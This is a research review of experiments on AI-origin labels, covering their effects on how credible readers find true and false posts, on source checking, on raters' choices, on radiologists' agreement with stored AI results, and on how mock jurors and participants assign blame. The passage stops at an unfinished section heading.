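Nobody asks people who read news stories or health posts online to look for mistakes, and these readers seldom learn whether they missed any. Supporters of public AI labels hope the labels will make them more critical. Lin and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, using posts they knew to be true or false.

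### A red label on science posts

In spring 2024, 433 people in China each read eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had written the posts from articles on an official website that debunks scientific rumours. Four posts were accurate and four repeated a rumour. Half were about food safety and half about preventing disease. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a line of red text at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

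The label made false posts more credible and true posts less credible. If it had made people read critically, only the false posts should have lost credibility. The table shows the averages from the researchers' statistical model, as differences from the average for true posts with the label.

| Relative credibility | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
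| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | −0.92 |

Readers rated credibility on a scale, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. A rough equivalent of sensitivity is the gap between the average ratings of true and false posts, divided by the spread of the ratings (about 0.93, calculated from the published standard errors). Sensitivity measured this way was about 0.9 without the label and about −0.1 with it, where 0 means that readers cannot tell true from false at all. Labelled posts also scored about a quarter of a point higher on average, so readers became slightly more accepting as well as less discerning.

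Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective and so accept false claims that sound factual, while true posts labelled as AI lose the authority of a human expert. They also suggest that widespread optimism about technology in China might explain why their results differ from those of Western studies, which have mostly found that labels lower credibility. But they did not measure how participants read the posts, so these explanations are guesses.

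A simpler possibility is that readers who saw the label stopped judging the content and gave the post whatever rating they thought AI writing deserved. Labelled true and false posts should then score about the same, and they did. People who dislike AI should also rate both kinds of labelled post lower, and they did so for the food posts. Among people with a low dislike of AI, the label added 1.42 points to false posts and took 0.19 from true ones. Among those with a high dislike, it added 0.69 to false posts and took 0.44 from true ones. For the disease posts, dislike of AI made a detectable difference only to the true ones. The label's wording may also have mattered, since "detected" could suggest that someone had examined the post and found nothing else wrong with it.

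The label's effect was no weaker among participants who were interested in the subject, and on false disease posts it was stronger. Theories of persuasion predict a weaker effect, because people who care about a topic should attend to the content and depend less on cues such as labels.

The result depends on four false posts. For someone with an average attitude to AI, the label raised the credibility of the two food rumours by 1.05 points. Since the average increase across both topics was 0.71, the increase for the two disease rumours must have been about 0.37. Lin and Zhang checked whether some posts were more credible than others, but that does not show whether the label had a similar effect on each one. They also picked true posts that people in a pilot study found credible and false ones that people mostly doubted, so the ratings of true and false posts had more room to converge than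 to move apart.

### Using the label as a shortcut

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, also found that labels reduced sensitivity, but the pattern was different. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts were illustrated with photographs and half with AI-generated images. Half the claims in each set were true, so the label "AI-Generated" did not indicate whether a claim was true. For example, one true post reported that Lady Gaga would appear in a television series and illustrated this with an AI-generated image.

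The researchers predicted that labels might make people think harder about every post, think harder about labelled posts only, or simply treat labelled posts as false. The results fitted the third prediction. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image, compared with 82.1% when the image had no label. But when labels were used, people also believed fewer of the true claims that came with AI images and more of the false claims that came with real photographs.

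Sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, while the threshold did not detectably change. The drop is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). More usefully, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a meaningful improvement, at least in this setting. Participants had been told to identify false claims, so they were already alert. Someone scrolling casually could increase their vigilance more, but has less reason to do so.

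The label made false claims more credible in the Chinese experiment and less credible in this one. The studies differed in country, wording and medium, and any of these could explain the difference. In both, people seem to have judged posts by the label, which did not help them tell true claims from false ones. Still, 75.7% of participants who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Lower belief without closer checking

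A label may also make no difference to how much a message persuades readers. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy and answered again. GPT-4o had written every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some were told that it was a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author.

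The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding an AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Within that interval, the label removed at most about 18% of the messages' influence. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them.

Participants noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed an AI was the author. But 31% of those shown no label believed this too, which would make any effect of the label harder to detect. The word "expert" in the label, which an ordinary "AI-generated" notice doesn't include, may also have offset some distrust.

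Persuasion is a poor measure of how carefully people check. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in the messages before the experiment, so a reader who looked up every claim would have found nothing wrong and might have been more persuaded as a result. The label did not make people resist the messages, but a critical reader had no particular reason to resist them.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* describes an experiment in which 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other half did, and were slightly less interested in learning about the policy. The label had no detectable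 effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

Unfamiliarity with AI seems to explain part of this penalty. Half the participants first read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. Among them, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among the rest. The researchers ran the survey in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure, so the penalty may be smaller now.

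A lower accuracy rating does not show that these readers checked the article more closely. The label appeared below the text, so many of them probably saw it only after they had finished reading, and they could have lowered their rating without rereading anything. The experiment also had no false version of the article, so it could not test whether the label made readers distrust false content in particular or just made them more sceptical overall.

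### Do readers look up the sources?

Requests to see a source are better evidence of checking than ratings are. Prajod, Cools and colleagues recorded such requests in a laboratory study with 40 people (*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, 2026). Each person read 12 short news articles, four per session, and could spend a token after each article to see its source.

No article in the first session mentioned AI. In the other two sessions, half the participants saw a one-line disclosure above each article. The other half saw a detailed one that described what the AI had done, mentioned a human editor and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants spent 0.31 tokens per article without a disclosure, 0.42 with the one-line version and 0.46 with the detailed version. With a disclosure, they made roughly one more source request for every seven to nine articles.

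The same increase might have appeared if no article had carried a disclosure, because the session without disclosures always came first. Participants wrongly believed that their tokens were limited, so it would have made sense to save them early on and spend them later. In interviews, 22 people mentioned interest in the topic as a reason for spending a token, eight said they had reached the last article, and only four mentioned AI.

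The increase was also uneven. There was essentially no increase for political articles written largely by AI. The published averages imply 0.44 tokens per article without a disclosure, 0.34 with a one-line disclosure and 0.45 with a detailed one. The analysis covers only 34 people, because Prajod and colleagues excluded six who had overlooked a disclosure. Outside the laboratory, enough readers overlook the notice that a platform would have to include them when estimating its effect.

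Even a real increase would be only a first step towards checking, because a token revealed the original news organisation's logo and headline. These would help a reader decide whether to trust the outlet, but not whether a figure in the article was right.

One part of the study suggests that trust and checking can change independently. Participants who saw the one-line disclosure requested more sources but trusted the articles about as much as before. Those who saw the detailed version trusted lifestyle articles less and were less willing to subscribe. An experiment that measured only trust would have missed any effect of the shorter notice on behaviour.

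The evidence about social media posts is based on what people say they would do. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research in which AI-origin labels reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels that warned of harm did more to discourage sharing.

### Posts without a label

When a platform labels only some AI content, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues described a similar "implied truth effect", in which putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to believe headlines without them. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that warnings in the first of the 2020 experiments lowered belief in flagged headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in the others by about 0.011.

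Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images carried the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened.

Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, so a neutral description of how the image was made had about the same effect as a warning. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much.

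Some increase was reasonable. With three of the six AI images labelled, three of the nine unlabelled images came from AI, so 67% of the unlabelled images were authentic, compared with 50% of all images. A participant who knew these proportions, and could not otherwise tell the images apart, should have raised their estimate by 17 percentage points. The actual increase was about two points on a 100-point scale. Participants did not know the proportions, but they evidently treated a missing label as only weak evidence that an image was authentic.

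Belief rose by 0.024 on the scale from 0 to 1 for authentic photographs, where more belief was correct, and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, where it was a mistake. The difference could be due to chance, so Pawelczyk and colleagues have only weak evidence about whether the side effect did more good or more harm.

In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people who saw labels on AI images became more willing to believe false claims with real photographs, but no more willing to believe true ones. Readers may have assumed that the platform had labelled everything false, or they may have focused so much on AI that they forgot about older tricks, such as misleading captions on genuine photographs. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi, on headlines, that found no such side effect.

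The two image experiments probably got different results on labels because they used different kinds of posts. The German researchers took their AI images from a fact-checking agency's files, so anyone who read "AI-generated" as "this did not happen" would usually have been right. In the other experiment, half the claims with AI images were true, so the same assumption was right only half the time. How reliable the assumption is on a real platform depends on how much of the labelled content there is false, and that share will fall as people use AI for more ordinary purposes.

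### Where people look on a labelled face

Ratings don't measure whether a label changes what people look at. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the gaze and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at 240 faces, half AI-generated and half photographed, for four seconds each. The faces appeared without a label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human", and many of the labels were deliberately wrong.

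When an AI-generated face had a label, people's eyes paused on the image about 4% more often, but each pause was about 5% shorter, and total viewing time did not clearly change. When a photograph had a label, the number of pauses barely changed, but people spent about 5% less time in total looking at it.

The extra pauses are weak evidence of closer inspection. The researchers counted pauses anywhere in the picture, including the corner where the label sat, so some of them may have come from reading the label. The analysis also combined "Made with AI" and "Made by a human" labels, so the result applies to labels in general. The software engineers who looked longer at code labelled as AI-written had several minutes for each file and could compare the code with a prompt.

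Mitrevska and colleagues measured brain activity with EEG, which records voltage changes at the scalp. They report a stronger response to labelled faces about a quarter of a second after the image appeared. Slightly later, they report a stronger response when the label contradicted the face's real origin. They interpret this as people first noticing the label, then comparing it with the face. However, the 95% intervals for both effects include zero (−0.03 to 0.40 and −0.02 to 0.36 microvolts), so this sequence is a hypothesis that a larger study would need to test.

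### Does it help to say that a human was involved?

An "AI-generated" label can give readers the impression that no person looked at the content. Prajod and colleagues say Altay and Gilardi used this to explain why people distrusted headlines labelled this way. If so, readers should be more favourable when the label also mentions a human.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 2,280 people read identical answers to patients' questions about matters such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. Labels credited the answers to a doctor, an AI or both together. In the first experiment, people found the advice less reliable when the label credited an AI than when it credited a doctor alone, by 0.28 standard deviations. The difference was 0.29 when the label credited both. Both AI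 labels also made the advice seem less empathetic, but neither made it seem harder to understand.

The second experiment, with a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. It described the joint source as a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented. People were still less willing to follow this advice than advice from a doctor alone. Readers apparently gave no weight to the doctor's review, although it should make the advice safer.

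At the end, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice. About 19% saved it when the advice was labelled as coming from a doctor, 19% when it was labelled as coming from AI and 23% when it was labelled as coming from both, but the differences were not significant. Saving a link shows curiosity more than trust, but people's ratings and actions again did not match. Reis and colleagues had no group without a label, so the gap in ratings may come from the word "doctor".

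The news study by Prajod and colleagues compared degrees of AI involvement more directly. Some disclosures described AI as an extra step in editing, and others described the article as "largely generated" by it. Trust differed little between the two. Subscriptions were lower for the heavier use of AI (38% against 50% with one-line disclosures, and 22% against 33% with detailed ones), but the study had so few participants that these gaps amount to a handful of people.

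A publisher's reason for using AI may also matter to readers. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it protected someone's privacy than when the publisher said it saved money. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used a photograph.

The medical experiments, like the weak result for AI-assisted comments in *Label Over Logic?*, give little reason to expect that changing a label from "AI-generated" to "AI-assisted" will improve readers' opinions much. None of these studies tested whether the change affects how many errors readers find.

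### Raters who followed swapped labels

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), online workers made 16,200 choices between a human-written text and an AI-generated one. They chose the more readable of two paragraphs, the summary that better captured a news article, or the more persuasive of two arguments. The texts had either no source labels, correct labels or swapped labels, with the AI's text marked "Human Generated" and the human's marked "AI Generated".

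| Share choosing the human-written text | No source labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Raters slightly preferred the AI's text when neither text was labelled, but once labels were added they mostly chose whichever text they believed a person had written. Swapping the labels changed the human text's share of choices by 32 to 37 percentage points. The change was largest for summaries, even though raters had the full article and could have compared both summaries with it.

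The design probably exaggerates the effect because the two labels appeared side by side. When two texts are about equally good, the label is the easiest way to choose between them. The effect was less than half as large for the literary passages in *The human-authorship halo*.

Zhu and colleagues warn that this preference could affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind of answers raters prefer. If raters favour text they think a human wrote, the model may learn to sound human instead of to be accurate or clear.

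The experiment supports this only in part. Raters who compare two answers from the same model know that both come from AI, so a source label cannot bias them towards either one. They could still guess from the style, but Zhu's raters guessed poorly without labels, identifying the human text about 50% of the time for readability and persuasion and 57% of the time for summaries. A bias towards human authorship would therefore push training in a consistent direction only for summaries, and only weakly. The risk of bias is greater when developers include human-written answers in the comparison and show raters which ones they are.

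## Radiologists whose AI results are kept on file, and the mock jurors who judge them

Unlike most people who believe a false post on social media, a radiologist who misses a cancer may have to explain why in court. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images. When they do, the AI label can be read not only by the radiologist but also by the patient's lawyer and whoever later judges the radiologist.

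Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his collaborators have tested how radiologists behave when they expect such a record and how members of the public judge them afterwards. Together, their studies suggest that a record of AI involvement rewards agreeing with the AI over checking it. The argument has five premises:

1. People who judge a missed diagnosis blame the radiologist more if the AI had found the disease.
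2. Agreeing with the AI carries less risk of blame, even when the AI is wrong.
3. Radiologists expect to be judged this way.
4. They therefore agree with the AI more often when its result will stay on file.
5. This extra agreement replaces checking.

### Results kept and results deleted

The most direct test of the fourth premise is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

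The first session involved no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, supposedly from a different AI program in each session. The researchers had actually chosen the results and used the same ones in all three sessions. The results were right for 78 patients and wrong for 12, of whom eight were healthy patients marked "Abnormal" and four were cancer patients marked "Normal".

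In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would be deleted. In the last session, the results were kept and a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI's result was "Abnormal". The table shows how often radiologists made the wrong decision about the 12 patients the AI got wrong.

| | No AI | Results deleted | Results kept | Results kept, with box |
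|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients sent for a scan (false positives) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Cancer patients not sent for a scan (false negatives) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

Seeing a wrong AI result increased radiologists' errors much more than expecting the hospital to keep that result. Wrong results that radiologists expected the hospital to delete raised false positives by 29 percentage points, and expecting the hospital to keep them added another 5.5. For false negatives, the increases were 24 and 6.3 points. The difference between kept and deleted results was statistically significant for false positives (p = 0.03) but not for false negatives (p = 0.13).

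The two differences are about the same size, but the second is less precise because it is based on four patients rather than eight. The results therefore don't show that the record affected only one kind of error.

Both differences also come from very few decisions. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist from the analysis, who had doubted the cover story and not noticed whether results were kept or deleted. The other five made 40 decisions about the eight healthy patients in each session, so 5.5 points is about two decisions. For the cancer patients, 6.3 points is about one decision out of 20. These counts are approximate because the published percentages come from a statistical model. A net change of two or three decisions could not be significant in a simple test comparing each radiologist's two answers to the same X-ray, so the p-value of 0.03 depends heavily on the model.

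The order of the sessions is also a problem. Three of the five radiologists had the "kept" session before the "deleted" one, and two had the reverse order. The session without AI always came first, and the one with boxes always came last. Adding boxes seemed to reduce false negatives (p = 0.04), even though the X-rays in question had no boxes because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left radiologists more attention for these. But by then the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

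Bernstein and colleagues expect the effects to be larger in practice, since nobody could sue these radiologists. That is plausible, but other features of the experiment could have made the effect of the record larger than it would be in a hospital. In the instructions, on a sample form and when reading the results aloud, the researchers mentioned whether the results would be kept, whereas a working radiologist may rarely think about what the software stores. The radiologists believed throughout that a senior colleague would compare their performance, so they expected to be judged even in the "deleted" session. All six are also listed as co-authors of the paper, although they learned the experiment's real purpose only afterwards.

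### Agreement, caution and checking

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might order more scans for everyone, whatever the AI says. That would raise false positives but lower false negatives. In this experiment, both were higher when the AI results were kept on file. Greater agreement with the AI would explain this better than greater caution. But the increase in false negatives could easily be chance, and either explanation fits the increase in false positives.

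Greater agreement is also not harmful in itself. On the 12 wrong results, keeping the record cost each radiologist about 0.7 extra errors:

(8 × 0.055) + (4 × 0.063) ≈ 0.69

This would be cancelled out if the record also raised radiologists' agreement with the 78 correct results by just under one percentage point, counting an unneeded scan and a missed cancer as equally bad. Bernstein and colleagues report that radiologists did better with AI than without it when the AI result was correct, but the article's main text does not compare kept with deleted results for those cases. The record could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy overall.

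The experiment does not show that radiologists agreed with the AI instead of checking the X-rays themselves, because the researchers did not measure reading time or gaze. A radiologist could examine an X-ray as carefully as ever, conclude that it is probably normal and still order an unneeded scan because the AI's "Abnormal" result is on file.

### Whom mock jurors blamed

In 2025, Bernstein's team published an experiment in *NEJM AI* on how potential jurors judge a radiologist in a lawsuit brought by a patient or the patient's family. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" answer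 counted as siding with the plaintiff.

| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, with error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the disease, the share of mock jurors siding with the plaintiff rose by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. This is good evidence for the first premise, at least among people reading a short description. But jurors in a real trial hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before they decide.

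Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls the extra blame an "AI penalty", but some of it may be reasonable. Someone who has been warned of a problem has more reason to look closely, and so may deserve more blame for missing it. Jurors might respond the same way to a warning from a colleague. No version of the case included one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the penalty is specific to AI.

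### What the error rates told jurors

Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. When the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, some jurors read that half of the AI's alerts were false (a false discovery rate of 50%). This reduced the share siding with the plaintiff by 24 percentage points, to slightly below the level with no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, some jurors read that only 1% of its "normal" results were wrong (a false omission rate of 1%), which reduced the share by 16 points.

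In the cancer case, the same information reduced the shares by only 5.6 and 7.1 points. With about 136 people per version, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the 50% figure well, but not the effect of the 1% figure. The 1% figure makes the AI look almost perfect, and jurors saw it only when the radiologist had agreed with the AI. They may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been very hard to see.

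An AI with a false omission rate of 1% can still miss half of all bleeds. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and that the AI flags 20 patients, ten of them correctly. Half of its alerts are false. It classifies the other 980 patients as normal, including ten with a bleed, so about 1% of its "normal" results are wrong. Both error rates match those in the experiment. Jurors who took the 1% figure to mean that this bleed was nearly invisible would have been too lenient.

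### When agreement protects the doctor

The evidence only partly supports the second premise, that agreeing with the AI is safer even when it is wrong. Half the jurors still sided against a radiologist who agreed with a wrong "normal" result and missed the bleed, not significantly fewer than when the radiologist missed it without AI (p = 0.33). Ordering a follow-up scan despite the "normal" result would have found the bleed and prevented the lawsuit. Radiologists who fear jurors therefore have little reason to agree when the AI finds nothing.

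When the AI result is "abnormal", however, a radiologist who wrongly rejects it faces the highest level of blame in the study, while one who accepts it risks ordering a scan the patient did not need. Nobody has asked mock jurors to judge the unneeded scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on these studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such scans cause patients anxiety and lead to further tests, and that everyone pays for them through higher healthcare spending. If radiologists respond to these incentives, keeping AI results on file should increase false positives but not false negatives.

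The evidence that agreeing with AI protects doctors is more direct when the AI recommends a treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient by accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

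In the scenario, the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer or a non-standard one. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compared accepting with rejecting the same advice. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives a non-standard one, so that comparison also changes the dose. Comparing their averages for the same dose shows how much the AI's support helped the doctor.

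| Who judged, and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| American public, non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 |
| German physicians, non-standard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |
| German public, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.30 |
| German public, non-standard | 4.80 | 4.73 | 0.07 |

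Americans judged the same harmful treatment more leniently if the AI had recommended it, whether the doctor gave the standard or the non-standard dose. The difference was significant among German physicians only for the non-standard dose, and among the German public only for the standard dose. Every scenario included an AI, so it is unclear from the ratings whether agreeing with it reduces blame or disagreeing adds to it. Either way, a doctor who expects to be judged has some reason to follow the AI's advice.

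### Jurors and the radiologist who looked twice

The blame for contradicting an AI varies. In 2026, Bernstein's team published another mock-jury experiment, in *Nature Health*, with 282 participants. The patient in the case was a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out bleeding in the brain before giving a drug that would make any bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

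In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's alert. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the alert, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading, a difference of about 22 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 33).

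The radiologist's error and the patient's injury were the same across conditions, so jurors were responding to how the radiologist had worked. When the radiologist had done the double reading, jurors blamed them about as much as participants in the earlier experiment blamed one who had no AI. This qualifies the argument about records, because disagreeing with the AI looks careless when the file contains only its alert and the radiologist's final report, but a file that also documents an independent reading can protect the radiologist.

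The experiment does not show why the double reading helped. Jurors may have valued an opinion formed without the AI, or given credit for looking twice. Having the radiologist read the scan twice after the alert would have separated these explanations. Jurors' approval is also no evidence that reading the scan before seeing the AI result catches more errors. Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that hospitals will have to weigh lower legal risk against longer reading times.

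### Does expecting to be judged make people check less?

None of these studies asked radiologists how they thought a jury would treat them, so the third premise rests on indirect evidence. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey in which more than half of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Many of them probably think about being sued, but that doesn't mean they expect more blame for contradicting an AI. None of the Danish doctors who explained their use of the AI tool for urinary infections mentioned liability.

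Older research suggests that the effect of expecting to be judged depends on what people know about their audience. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four controversial issues, such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify their answers to another participant, and they shifted their answers towards that person's politics if they knew them. If they didn't, and had not yet committed to an answer, they thought about the issues in more complex ways. People who had already taken a position mostly looked for reasons to defend it.

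A radiologist who assumes that a court will side with the AI may treat its stored result as the audience's known opinion, and agree with it to avoid trouble. If the hospital stores no result, the radiologist cannot do this, and the prospect of being judged might encourage more careful thought. The comparison with views on capital punishment is loose, because that question has no correct answer, whereas a court will usually know whether the patient had cancer. Agreeing with the AI is a poor defence if the radiologist could have seen that it was wrong.

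*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) reports a similar pattern. Participants estimated the value of a house, saw an estimate from an algorithm or an estate agent, and could then revise their own. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, and others needed it for a loan application that an outsider would read. When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, those filling in the application gave the algorithm more weight than those deciding whether to sell. In a further experiment, people favoured the algorithm more when they aimed to be objective than when they aimed to be accurate.

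This supports the idea that people rely on an algorithm more when they have to defend a figure to someone else. It may not apply directly to Bernstein's radiologists, who had received a general measure of the AI's accuracy. In the house study, giving people a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased their reliance on the algorithm less for the loan application than for the decision to sell.

Other experiments do not suggest that accountability generally reduces checking. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator, although pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with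 an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were held accountable.

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may have no effect. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 students chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Students who read that they were responsible for the decision did not look at significantly more information than a control group or choose better applicants. Those who read that the system could make errors opened more pages of detailed information in the first task (15.2 on average, compared with 8.3), but did not choose better applicants either.

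Kupfer and colleagues point to earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer only for its outcome. A stored AI result records whether the radiologist agreed with the AI, not how carefully the radiologist looked. Parikh and Lexa say that some radiologists now add a sentence to their reports explaining why they reject an AI's false alarm, and warn that this slows the radiologists down. Agreeing with the alarm requires no explanation, so disagreeing takes them longer even if nobody sues them.

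## Who is blamed, and who loses trust, when AI use is disclosed

Someone who writes a report with AI can often choose whether to tell its readers, whereas a radiologist may have no say in whether the hospital keeps an AI's result. Telling readers may look like a way to shift blame for mistakes. Readers might blame the AI instead of the author, or they might blame the reviewer, who saw the label and should have checked. Authors might also feel free to take less care once they have warned readers, which would directly add errors. A shift in blame would affect accuracy only if it led someone to work differently.

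### Does the AI take the blame?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 people in total, on how people assign responsibility when a two-member team handling a bank's loan applications makes a mistake. A human employee worked with either an AI system or a second employee. An investigation found that the team had, for example, discriminated against applicants or lent people more than they could repay, but the scenario did not say which member had caused this. Participants used sliders to divide the responsibility between the two. In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

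The table shows how much of the responsibility, out of 100, participants gave to the employee.

| Experiment and mistake | Employee was | Partner was human | Partner was AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | the participant | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
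| 3: loans too large to repay | the participant | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | the participant | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |
| 4: discrimination | someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |

On average, the employee received about ten more points when the partner was an AI. This was true even when participants were judging themselves, and a filing error produced about the same shift as falsified finances. (The paper's summary table gives 65.6 for the falsification case, but only the 64.6 in its text fits the reported statistical tests.)

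Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to decide how to act. In the second experiment, participants also rated which team member had more autonomy, and the employee scored about 18 points higher when the partner was an AI. In a mediation analysis, this accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average effect on responsibility, or about 44%. The results did not support two other explanations. Working with an AI did not measurably threaten participants' sense of their own worth. Participants did think the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

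Participants rated autonomy only after they had assigned responsibility, so the evidence on autonomy has the same weakness as the Greek teachers' ratings of the grader.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants had no good reason to blame the human more, since the scenario contained no evidence against either member. But a person can question an AI's output and refuse to go along with it, which is a reason to expect more of the person. The sliders always added up to 100, so they measured each member's share of the blame, not the amount. Participants who mainly blamed the bank's managers or the AI's developer had no way to say so. Participants also disagreed more about the AI than about a second employee. In the falsification case, their answers were about twice as spread out when the partner was an AI.

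These experiments do not compare an author who discloses AI use with one who does not disclose it. Without a disclosure, readers would probably assume that the author had worked alone, leaving no partner to share the blame. In the six comparisons, the AI received between 35 and 52 points of blame, less than a human partner did.

### An AI that took blame for a failed conversation

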